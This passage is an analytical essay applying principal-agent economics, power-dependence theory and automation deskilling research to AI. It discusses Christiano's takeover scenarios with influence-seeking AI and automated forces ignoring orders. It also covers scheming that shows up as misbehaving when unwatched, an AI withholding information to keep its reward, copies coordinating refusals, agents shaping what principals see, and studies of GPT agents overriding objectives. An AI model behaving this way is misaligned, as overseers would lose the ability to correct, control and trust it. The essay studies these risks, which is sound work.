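Giving the agent the formal right to decide can also benefit the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model, because an agent whom nobody can overrule has more reason to study the options. In the worked example, again with β = 0.5, giving this right to the less capable manager would lower the principal's payoff from 0.33 to 0.30, while giving it to the more capable one would raise her payoff from 0.44 to 0.50. But if α later fell to 0.1, she would get only 0.10. Had she kept the right to decide, she would get 0.28 if she still had her skill and 0.18 if she had lost it.

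Aghion and Tirole also describe a compromise, which they call contingent delegation. The agent goes ahead without asking, and the principal can still stop a project once it has started, but only at a high cost, so she steps in only when the loss from letting it run is large. They compare this with impeaching a president. The arrangement works only if she can still recognise a bad project.

### Applying the models to AI

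Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to an organisation that can assign a decision to either an employee or an AI system. The AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants. But the organisation may also want the employee to make an effort to learn what the options are worth, and the employee needs a reason to make it. When the organisation wants that effort, it is more likely to let the employee decide, to invest less in making the AI reliable, and to adopt an AI that may be biased.

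A Stanford Graduate School of Business article about the paper (2020) compares the risk of relying on AI to falling asleep at the wheel. The reason is in the first equation of Aghion and Tirole's model, where studying the options yourself adds little if the other party usually finds a good enough one. An organisation might therefore sensibly choose a worse AI to keep its people alert.

This result is theoretical, though, and holds only while the firm wants the employee's effort. If AI became so much better than the employee that this effort added almost nothing, the firm would have no commercial reason to preserve it. The firm might still want the employee's judgement as insurance against the AI's interests diverging from its own, but it would have to value that insurance before anything went wrong. In the worked example, the principal whose skill lapses would see only that her payoff had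 risen.

The principal in these models knows α, so she knows how far to trust the agent. Users of an AI system often have to guess this, and a record of good proposals on ordinary matters may be little guide to unusual ones. The agent in the models also admits when he has found nothing, whereas AI systems sometimes give confident answers that they have no basis for. Approving such an answer is closer to the blind choice that the principal was trying to avoid.

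The master in the model also knows that several projects exist, that one would suit her best and that study could reveal it, though she cannot tell them apart. A real master may know only the options that the servant has listed. If a steward never mentions that the landowner could sell a field, she doesn't realize she is missing an option, so she has no reason to look into it. Similarly, someone who asks an AI system for the three best treatments for an illness may compare them carefully and never learn of a fourth. The equations leave this problem out because the master in the model chooses how hard to study, which requires some idea of what there is to learn.

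Aghion and Tirole also treat congruence as fixed. They note that a principal might raise it through recruitment, training, career design or rules on what subordinates may do, all of which make the agent's choices suit her better. They do not consider an agent who changes what she wants, perhaps without intending to, by always presenting his own favourite in the best light. If such an agent raised α to 1 in the worked example, she would stop studying and approve everything, and her payoff would be 1, the highest possible. Her payoff would be the same if he had come to share her original aims, so we can't tell from it whether he now serves her or has taught her to like what he was going to do anyway.

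## Does a smarter agent cost its principal more?

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a more capable agent leaves the principal better off as long as their interests stay fairly close. In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used results of this kind to dispute AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's forecast of how people might lose control to AI. The dispute was largely about agency rents, which are what an agent gains, beyond the least he would accept for the work, because the principal cannot fully watch or replace him.

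*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives an example that shows where the rent comes from. A gold miner makes a $2,000 find two times in three if he works hard and one time in three if he shirks. Otherwise the mine yields $500. The owner sees the gold but not the effort. Without a bonus the miner shirks, and she earns $1,000 on average. The smallest bonus that gets him to work is $100 for a $2,000 find, which raises her average profit to about $1,433. But with that bonus he could make about $33 on average by shirking, so working must leave him at least that much after allowing for his effort, and this $33 is his rent. If she could watch him, she would have to pay only for the effort.

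To extend the example with invented figures, suppose a more skilled miner makes the big find five times in six if he works and half the time if he shirks. The same bonus is enough to make him work, because working improves his chances by as much as before. His rent rises to $50, but her profit also rises, to about $1,667, so she still prefers to hire him.

Rents are only one way a principal can lose by delegating. A landowner who demands a receipt for every nail may leave his steward no rent and still get a badly run estate. Hanson calls this second kind of loss, where the principal gets less of what he wants, an agency failure.

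### Christiano's forecast

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes two ways in which people could lose control without one powerful AI suddenly taking over. The first begins with trial and error, which works well for goals that are easy to measure. It can show what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether he should. Machine learning does trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects it to help people pursue measurable stand-ins, such as fewer reported crimes, sooner than it helps them get what they really want, such as less crime. Investors might own ever more profitable companies while advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is having an effect on the world. People would correct the measures until the job became too complex for them. Since they would be getting richer, they might never agree that anything had gone wrong.

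The second way involves AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep the systems that do well in training, and a system that seeks influence would do well because that is how it gains influence. Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen. Training changes systems gradually, so they might already be doing roughly the right thing before they are sophisticated enough to behave well just to gain influence. But if influence-seeking systems did pass training, weeding them out would require overseers who could out-think them. Once people could no longer do that, they would have to automate the overseers, which might also seek influence.

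Some versions of this end in a visible catastrophe. In a quieter one, military leaders give an order, their automated forces ignore it, and the leaders learn that they have only "nominal authority", which is formal but not real.

### Hanson's reply

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson took Christiano to mean that rents and failures would grow so much faster than the benefits of AI that people would end up worse off than before. He thought it more plausible that they grow roughly in proportion to the benefits, so that people who do twice as much through agents lose about twice as much to them and still come out ahead.

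According to Hanson, economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents are more of a problem, all else being equal. Their models usually assume a perfectly rational agent, which he calls "infinitely smart", and the rents such agents earn are still modest. He asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing ministers. He writes that it is far from obvious that the child would do worse on average with more capable ministers, and he suspects the opposite. He puts the burden of argument on anyone who thinks AI is different.

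His point about perfectly rational agents is weaker than it sounds, because models in which every agent is perfectly rational cannot show what happens as agents get smarter. The principals in these models are usually perfectly rational too, so they have no trouble understanding what the agent might do.

Christiano also denied predicting unusually high rents. He compared AI to a rising China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless there is a conflict. He worried that AI systems would collectively accumulate rents, so that people's share of influence over the future would shrink even as their wealth grew. In the mine example, the owner gains from hiring the better miner, but the miner also has more to save, and the example doesn't limit how he uses his savings.

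### What agency research leaves out

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, checked whether the research supports Hanson. After extensive searching and conversations with contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a firm that exploits the mistakes of the people it contracts with. Carlier and Davidson did not say how they searched, which makes it harder to check whether they missed any papers.

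A few models include a principal who doesn't know everything the agent can do. In one, an employer is unaware that a worker can improve short-run results at the expense of later ones. The worker does so, and the employer predictably loses. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a more extreme case, which they partly remembered from a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Someone rewards an AI system for cutting carbon dioxide, thinking that carbon capture is the only way to do it. If a chemical reaction that kills everyone would also work, the reward encourages that too. Garrett suggested that economists may neglect such models because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions, and he warned against treating this neglect as evidence that such harm cannot happen.

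Carlier and Davidson also found that small changes in the models' assumptions can change the conclusions, so they expect no general answer to how large AI rents will be. Rents tend to rise when a task is complex and hard to monitor, which may happen as AI improves. But AI systems are cheap to copy, and competition between them could push rents down.

Finally, rents do not measure what the agent does with them. If an employee buys a gun with his earnings and later shoots his employer, the harm to the employer is not an agency rent.

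Hanson was not persuaded, replying that people can object to any theory in any field by saying that its conclusions depend on its assumptions. He argued that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have good reason to model this if it mattered much. He also said that existing models with less rational principals and perfectly rational agents showed no huge extra rents. When asked for examples, he linked to three papers, but the person who had asked reported that each paper limited either the agent's rationality or both sides' rationality equally.

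Hanson is roughly right that economists have not found that smarter agents are worse for less capable principals, but this is less useful than he thought because they have hardly studied the question.

### The child monarch's protections

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, answered the child-monarch example with real child kings in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019). Edward V of England was twelve when his protector deposed him, became Richard III and probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong 36 days into his reign. Armstrong argues that agents betray their principals completely when they can get away with it, and that economists mostly study settings in which institutions stop them.

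A reader objected that a list of deposed children proves little without evidence that ministers depose children more often than they depose adults. Armstrong doesn't compare the two rates, and he himself points out that advisers have overthrown many adult rulers. His cases are good evidence that agency can fail completely without enforcement, but they don't show that a wider gap in ability makes failure more likely.

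Hanson's child may still do well with brilliant ministers, but only if something, such as other ministers, keeps them in check. Edward V had his mother's relatives to counter Richard, but Richard arrested their leader before the boy reached London. Rival AI systems could also check one another, though copies of one model may share the same faults and may find it easy to coordinate. Hanson lists such coordination as a source of trouble.

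A rich child is also protected by the courts, which can remove a dishonest trustee. The judges are about as capable as the trustee, so the child's own ignorance matters less. If AI systems became much more capable than any human, human judges would be in much the same position as the child. They could use AI to help, but they would then depend on that AI being trustworthy.

A child monarch also becomes more capable with time, so a minister who robs a twelve-year-old may have to answer to a twenty-year-old who can read the accounts. With AI, the gap in ability could widen instead, because the systems are improving faster than the people they serve. But people train these systems and can try to shape their aims, which is a large advantage that no child monarch had.

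Carlier and Davidson also offer the reassurance that if people could not enforce agreements with AI systems, they would quickly notice and stop using the systems. This assumes that the failure would be visible and that people could easily stop, so it is least reassuring where people depend on AI most.

### Ministers who know when to betray

One economic model does make a more capable agent more dangerous. In Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's "Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011), an outside enemy threatens a ruler, and a more competent vizier, or chief minister, is better at judging when he would gain from betraying the ruler. According to Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, this was the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

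Suppose, using invented numbers, that the minister's post is worth 1 to him, joining a successful plot is worth 2, and joining a failed one is worth 0 because the ruler executes him. Three plots in ten would succeed with his help, and none would succeed without it. A dull minister can't tell which plots are strong, so joining one is worth only 0.6 to him on average, and he stays loyal. A clever minister can tell, so he joins only the three that will succeed.

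If only one plot in a hundred could succeed, the ruler might accept the risk to get better advice. A weaker ruler has more reason to choose the dull minister. But when more than half of plots would succeed, even the dull minister joins, so choosing him no longer protects the ruler.

In this example only the minister's ability changes, and the ruler's risk increases with it. This is a limited counterexample to Hanson's general claim, because it depends on having no court to stop the minister, and the ruler is weak because he is easy to overthrow, not because he reasons badly. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called it a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin found that repression raises the stakes for a ruler, who then cares more about loyalty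 and less about competence, and so makes worse decisions.

Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, point out that economists studying such relationships have always taken for granted who is the principal and who is the agent. In their model, the minister can seize power and become the ruler. As Gehlbach describes the results, a ruler who is too incompetent to be confident of winning a contest for power hires no deputy, because the rents he would have to share to prevent a coup exceed the benefit of having one. His example is Idi Amin of Uganda, who often served as his own defence minister. Most dictators choose a deputy of middling ability, as Stalin did with Molotov. Only very able rulers, such as Atatürk, can safely take on very able deputies.

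On this model, a weak principal should turn down a much stronger agent if the agent would want to take over. It is unclear whether AI systems would want to, and a firm or army that refuses strong AI may be at a disadvantage against rivals that use it.

### Contracts with AI systems

Ministers and miners know a lot about what their principals want without being told. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) compare an AI system's reward function, which scores its actions during training, to a contract that cannot cover every circumstance. If someone pays a worker for each box she carries across a room and a vase appears in her path, she walks around it. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and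 Hadfield conclude that AI would need to learn to predict what a community would condemn, and to count that against an action.

They also cite a result relevant to Christiano's first kind of failure. When an agent has one task that is easy to measure and another that is not, the principal may do better to weaken the reward for the first, so that the agent doesn't neglect the second. More speculatively, they suggest that an AI system that expects people to rewrite its reward might withhold information to keep the old one. People might then have to "buy out" the system, as one party to a contract pays another to accept new terms.

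It is unclear what a principal could pay an AI agent with. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that incentive pay doesn't work on AI agents, so principals are left with monitoring them and building in limits on what they can do. Giving an agent more freedom to act means less review, but more can go wrong.

Rauba and colleagues are more hopeful about incentives. They treat scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its principal doesn't share, as two familiar problems. A system that misbehaves when no one is watching is like the shirking miner, and one that behaves well until people trust it with more is like a seller who hides a car's defects. They note that checking a system's work becomes impractical once the checking takes a person longer than doing the task.

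There is little direct evidence on whether smarter AI agents cost their principals more. Phelps and Ranson (2023), whose abstract appears in a comment under Hanson's post, found that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. GPT-4, the later model, adhered more rigidly to its earlier training, while GPT-3.5 responded in a more nuanced way when the information asymmetry changed. The study covers only two old models and one task, so it cannot establish a trend.

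None of this recent work on AI quite models a principal who reasons less well than the agent. In Rauba and colleagues' account, the principal mainly lacks information. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) assumes an AI system that follows its instructions and has no interests of its own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) comes closer, with an agent that is more capable than the principal and somewhat misaligned. Because the agent can do more, it will face different problems from those the principal would have faced, so she has to compare how well it would handle its problems with how well she would handle hers. A landowner whose brilliant steward moves the estate into foreign trade has to make the same comparison, and judge how well he will handle kinds of deals she has never seen.

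## When being needed becomes bargaining power

The gold miner earned his rent because the owner could not see how hard he worked. A servant who is hard to replace can also demand more, even if his master watches everything he does. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson built a general theory of power on this point. He treated power as a feature of a relationship rather than a personal trait, because the same person may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another.

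### Power as the other side's dependence

In Emerson's theory, A depends on B if B can help A get something A wants. The dependence rises with how much A wants it and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere, after counting the cost of switching. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson then sets each side's power equal to the other side's dependence:

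P_AB = D_BA and P_BA = D_AB

If a landowner badly needs her steward and he could easily find a post on another estate, he has the advantage. If they need each other equally, neither has an advantage, but each may still have a great deal of power over the other. Either can have this power without using it. It becomes visible when one of them demands something the other would rather not give, so a steward who has power but never makes demands may look powerless.

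Emerson thought unequal relationships were unstable, because the stronger side tends to use its advantage and the weaker side looks for relief. His theory allows four ways to restore the balance, which the landowner could use as follows:

- She can care less about what the steward provides, for example by giving up farming and letting the land.
- She can find another source, perhaps by having her daughter learn to keep the accounts.
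- She can make the steward want something that only she can give. Emerson's main example is status, which costs the giver little and which many people value highly.
- She can reduce the steward's alternatives, for example by agreeing with her neighbours that none of them will hire him. Emerson associates this with coalitions of weaker parties, such as organised labour.

She may instead change her values so that giving in hurts less. Emerson calls this cost reduction, and it does not change the imbalance. A landowner who has learned to like her steward's plans no longer minds his power, but she is no better able to refuse his next demand.

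Emerson reports experiments in which people conformed more to a group the more they cared about it, and less if other groups accepted them. These results support both halves of his definition of dependence, though not specifically for masters and servants. Of his four remedies, giving status is the hardest to use on an AI system, since it is unclear what such a system would want from its user. Giving status may work on the company that supplies the system.

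### The men who could repair the machines

Emerson also asked why people value physicists above plumbers, and suggested that the main reason is that physicists are harder to replace. In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) applied similar reasoning to departments and traced their power to the division of labour. Under this theory, as Niv Ahituv and Nava Carmi summarise it in a 2007 abstract on ScienceGate, a department has more power when it copes better with uncertainty, is more central to the organisation and has staff who are harder to replace. Hospital cleaners are central because no ward can run for long without them, but a hospital can usually replace them.

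The evidence for strategic contingencies theory is mixed. Carol Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities, and found partial support for a modified version in which the effect of other factors on a department's power depends on whether the department controls the uncertainties that matter. Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, argues that the theory remains open to the kind of criticism made of earlier models, that they neglected power processes. For instance, someone has to decide which department handles which uncertainty, and that decision is itself a use of power.

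The best-known case comes from French tobacco factories. In *O Fenômeno Burocrático*, the Portuguese translation of his 1963 book, the sociologist Michel Crozier describes a state monopoly in which rules governed almost everything. Seniority determined who got which job, and detailed rules covered what to do after a machine stopped. But the rules could not determine when a machine would stop or how long the repair would take. Machines stopped unusually often because the raw material varied. Only the maintenance workers could deal with these stoppages, and nobody else in the workshop knew enough to check their work.

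If a stoppage lasted more than an hour and a half, the production workers had to make up the lost output. If it went on even longer, the factory could move them to worse-paid jobs that nobody wanted, or reassign posts by seniority and break up their teams. They therefore tried to get the best possible treatment from the maintenance man. The foremen had formal authority in the workshop but could do nothing about the problem that mattered most to the workers. The more contented foremen were generally those who had resigned themselves to this.

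Crozier notes that comparable factories in France and abroad handled the same technical problem much better. So the maintenance workers owed their power partly to the rules, which had removed nearly every other uncertainty. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of the same book, Crozier argues more generally that experts are strongest where rules govern everything except their own task. Others resent the experts' privileges and press for still more rules and centralisation, which can make any remaining uncertainty more valuable to whoever controls it. People also have a reason to keep their methods secret, because secrecy helps make them indispensable.

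Dependence on a machine can give power to the people who look after it. In a firm where AI systems do the routine work, for example, the few engineers who can get the systems running again may have bargaining power.

### Renegotiating after the commitment

The production workers needed the maintenance men from the start, but often a master has plenty of choice at first and loses it by adapting to one servant. Once the master has committed and can no longer replace that servant, the servant can renegotiate the terms. Economists call this hold-up.

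Hart and Moore describe a simple case of this in *Incomplete Contracts and Ownership*. A buyer will need a service later, but neither side can yet say exactly what it will be. Meanwhile, the buyer makes an investment, specific to this relationship, that raises the service's value to him. The two sides can't write a contract about that investment.

Suppose, for example, that a firm can spend 30 on reorganising its work around one supplier's AI system, which would raise the system's value to the firm from 50 to 100. The supplier can provide the system at no cost, and the two agree on a price only after the firm has decided whether to reorganise, splitting the value equally. If the firm reorganises, it gets 50 but has already spent 30, so it is left with 20. If it doesn't, it gets 25. A firm that foresees this won't reorganise, although doing so would have made the two sides together better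 off by 20. If it reorganises without foreseeing this, it will end up paying 50 for the system instead of 25.

The firm also can't look up a fair price. Oliver Hart points out in *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm* that once such a relationship is under way, outside markets no longer show what each side would be giving up.

One remedy is ownership. The economist Oliver Williamson thought an employee was less likely than an independent contractor to hold up his employer, but Hart objects that Williamson never explained exactly why. Hart and Moore's *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990) offers an explanation. An owner can dismiss some of a firm's workers and keep the rest, whereas an outside customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. Similarly, a company that runs an AI system on its own computers may be able to replace the system and keep the computers,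 the data and the staff who know them, while a company that rents all of this as one service can only give up the whole service.

### How the number of servants changes the price

The equal split in the example was an assumption. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to work out how the split depends on who needs whom, called the Shapley value. If the parties to a project arrive one at a time, and each receives whatever its arrival adds to the output, a party's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all possible orders of arrival.

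Suppose that a master and at least one of *k* equally good servants together produce 100, and that neither the master alone nor any group of servants without him can produce anything. If the parties arrive in random order and each gets what his arrival adds, the master gets 100 unless he comes first. Each of the *k* + 1 parties is equally likely to come first, so the master gets 100*k*/(*k* + 1) on average. A servant adds 100 only if he arrives second, after the master, so he gets 100/(*k*(*k* + 1)) on average.

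| Number of servants | Master gets | Each servant gets | Servants get together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 | 20 |
| 9 | 90 | 1.1 | 10 |

Adding a second servant raises the master's share the most, and each later one raises it less. But if the four servants act as a group, the master can no longer turn to one when another refuses, so the split returns to 50–50 and each servant gets 12.5 instead of 5.

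Such a combination is hard to hold together because each servant would like the others to combine without him. If three servants combine and the fourth stays out, the master bargains with two parties, the combination and the outsider, and each gets 16.7. The three servants must split their 16.7 among themselves. The outsider keeps his whole share, which is more than the 12.5 he would get by joining.

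The maintenance workers dealt with this problem by putting pressure on one another. Crozier showed the detailed results of his interviews to seven of them, most of whom had been less keen on their trade than their colleagues when he interviewed them. As a group, they still gave him the official view of their trade. Those who privately disagreed let the others speak and appeared to approve, although they knew he remembered what they had told him. He also found that maintenance workers who insisted on being moderate towards their rivals soon became outsiders.

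A master can also lose by letting another party become necessary. According to Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Hart, Nobel Laureate* (2016), the key point of Hart and Moore's 1990 paper is that people who are not essential shouldn't gain the power to block a project. The paper's example is a voyage involving a tycoon, a boat owner and a chef. With invented figures, if the voyage is worth 90 and needs all three, each has a Shapley value of 30. If the tycoon already owns the boat, he and the chef get 45 each. A chef who must first spend 40 on learning to cook at sea will do it only if the tycoon owns the boat.

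### Whether copies of an AI system count as one servant

By the formula, someone who can run a thousand copies of an AI model should keep 99.9% of the value if each copy counts as a separate servant. Whether each does depends on whether the others would keep working when one refuses. In Emerson's theory, a coalition exists only if its members deal with the outsider as a single actor, so the number of copies alone doesn't determine how much bargaining power they have.

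If a copy refuses because of random variation in its answers, the user has a real alternative, which is to ask another copy. But if every copy would refuse the same request for the same reason, the thousand copies give the user no more choice than one would, even if they never communicate. Copies may also stay united more reliably than human servants. The fourth servant stays out because he wants the 16.7 for himself. Copies that all want the same result, and don't care which of them is paid, have no such reason to stay out, though copies with separate aims might.

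A model from a rival developer is therefore a more valuable alternative for the user than another copy of the same model, as long as the rival model isn't also disposed to refuse. The number of copies a user can run has little effect on the price, because the developer sets it. The user's bargaining power over price depends instead on how many developers they could switch to without too much expense or disruption. A developer with many customers also depends little on any one of them. Emerson describes the same imbalance between a single lender and the many house builders who need loans, and expects the builders to welcome a new lender.

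### A higher price and the power to set aims

A plumber called to a burst pipe at midnight can charge three times the usual rate, but he does not decide where the bathroom goes. The Shapley example likewise concerns only how to divide what the parties produce, and it assumes they agree on what to produce.

Crozier's maintenance workers had a good deal of power in the workshop, where they could affect how long a machine stood idle, but not over the monopoly's rules or the terms of their own careers. They wanted to compete for posts as assistant engineers, which the rules made impossible. Management was willing to make them foremen, but they did not want that.

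A servant can, however, ask for a say in decisions instead of money. Emerson deliberately did not limit power to one area of life. He wrote that someone who depends on another person for love might be drawn into crime. The servant must want a say in the master's decisions, and it helps greatly if he controls the agenda, meaning the options the master chooses from.

Suppose a landowner wants 40 acres drained and judges any plan only by how far it is from 40. Her steward would like to drain 100, and only he can organise the work. If she names the figure, she gets her 40 acres, though perhaps at a high price. But if he can offer her 79 acres or nothing, she accepts, because 79 is slightly closer to 40 than zero is. She still has the right to refuse, but she ends up with nearly twice the acreage she wanted. If she could get 30 acres drained without him, she would turn down anything above 50.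 Having an alternative therefore helps her get a plan closer to the one she wants, as well as a lower price. If she becomes more dependent on him, he can move her further from 40 acres.

The offer also depends on his willingness to carry out the threat. If she expects him to come back with a plan for 40 acres rather than lose his post, she can refuse and wait. An indispensable group may have no power because it cannot organise a refusal or survive the punishment for one. Refusal need not be open. Crozier describes French public employees who brought work almost to a halt by following every rule to the letter. Their managers had to bargain for cooperation because the rules could not cover everything.

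An AI system with no aims of its own has no reason to threaten anyone, so it gains no bargaining power from being needed, though its supplier may gain a lot. But a servant, human or AI, can have real authority without threatening or bargaining, by deciding which options the master hears about. For example, a steward has this authority if he never mentions that a field could be sold.

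## How masters lose the skill to direct

A landowner who used to keep her own accounts might think of selling a field even if her steward never mentioned it, but one who has forgotten how the accounts work, or never learned, is unlikely to. The worked example of a principal whose skill lapses does not explain how the lapse happens. Evidence on that comes mainly from control rooms, cockpits and hospitals.

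### Doing, judging and asking

Directing a servant involves skills that are easy to confuse. One is doing the work, such as adding up the rents. Another is judging the work, such as noticing that a repair bill is too high. A third is knowing what to ask for, which can depend on knowing that a lease can be renegotiated.

A master can direct work he can't do himself. A patient who doesn't know how to set a broken arm can still see whether it has healed straight. But he can't easily tell whether a surgeon was right to operate on his back, because he never finds out how he would have felt without the operation. When results are hard to check, people mostly judge the work by how it was done, which takes some of the skill of doing it. So losing the ability to do the work threatens a master's control mainly when he also loses his judgement or his sense of what is possible.

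### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation can weaken the skills it still relies on. She was writing mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator stands by. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but still give them the tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

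Taking manual control requires practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, whereas a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. If the output starts to swing, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his last adjustment. He usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, and he then needs more skill than normal.

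The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act quickly after an alarm has no time for this.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making the operator write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

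Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. He can't follow them as fast as the computer makes them, so he can only judge whether they seem acceptable. She calls this "an impossible task", because if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, he has no good way to tell which of them to accept.

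That is too strong as a general claim, since checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Anyone can test whether a key fits a lock without knowing how to cut keys. Her argument applies best where a wrong decision looks much like a right one, and she gives a reason why automation can make this common. A good control system hides a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, a heating system with a worsening leak can keep the house warm by working harder, so the leak may go unnoticed until the system reaches its limit.

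The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the fewest chances to practise. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Whatever their reasons, running it manually presumably gave them more practice than the designers had intended.

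Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and did not measure how much skill operators lose. If she is right, someone who supervises automation for years will do worse when it is switched off, particularly in unusual situations.

### Pilots with the automation switched off

Airline pilots are a good test of this because they learn to fly by hand and then spend much of their careers supervising automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator of that aircraft for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. They flew with different amounts of automation and had a copilot who carried out routine requests but did not offer advice or point out problems.

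The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they even sometimes practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows pilots which way to steer. Yet without either aid, they went off course in only one of 48 assignments during the arrival phase. They strayed from their assigned speed more often than with full automation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

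They had much more trouble with navigation when they had to use radio beacons instead of the flight computer. All but one could still tune the equipment, so they hadn't forgotten the procedure. What they found hard was keeping track of where they were and what came next:

- Four pilots failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart.
- Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing if they could not complete it.
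- Three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach.
- Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

Only one pilot got through the whole exercise without any of the errors the researchers recorded.

The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings that normally report instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When one altimeter gave a false reading, every pilot said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five drifted from their assigned altitude. In another test, all the airspeed readings were wrong, and 15 of the 16 pilots let the aircraft come close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Half of them set off the stall warning at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in regular retraining did no better than the others.

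Casner and his colleagues regularly asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings in the airspeed test (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing lose the thinking skills it replaces. But the correlations don't establish this, because pilots whose minds wander may simply be less careful during a test.

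A larger weakness of the study is that it tested the pilots only once. Nobody knows how well the same 16 people would have done before years of automated flying, or how pilots who had always navigated by beacon would have done. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment with a before-and-after comparison, in which researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and ability to recognise abnormal situations had declined significantly. Together, the two studies make a fairly good case that thinking skills fade faster than hand-eye skills, though the earlier one involved no automation.

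This is a problem for a master, who can manage without the hand-eye skills but needs to notice when something is wrong and work out why. A pilot in the altimeter test who sees that his instruments disagree has only begun to form a contrary view, because he still has to work out which instrument to trust.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

More direct evidence comes from doctors who use AI in colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

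*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses records from four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. After that, the system was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

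The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

The study was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, doctors would have found fewer even if their skill had not changed.

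Another of the study's results suggests the same thing. In the second period, examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% doctors had found without AI in the first period. The difference could be due to chance. But if AI helps doctors find adenomas, as many randomised trials report, one would expect the rate to have risen unless the patients had changed or the doctors were looking less carefully even with the AI on. Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude that those trials may have overstated AI's benefit, because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

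Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, adds in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that it is unclear whether all the later patients without AI were randomly assigned to go without it. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect what they found. Detection was below the American target of 35% throughout, so the result may not apply to American doctors.

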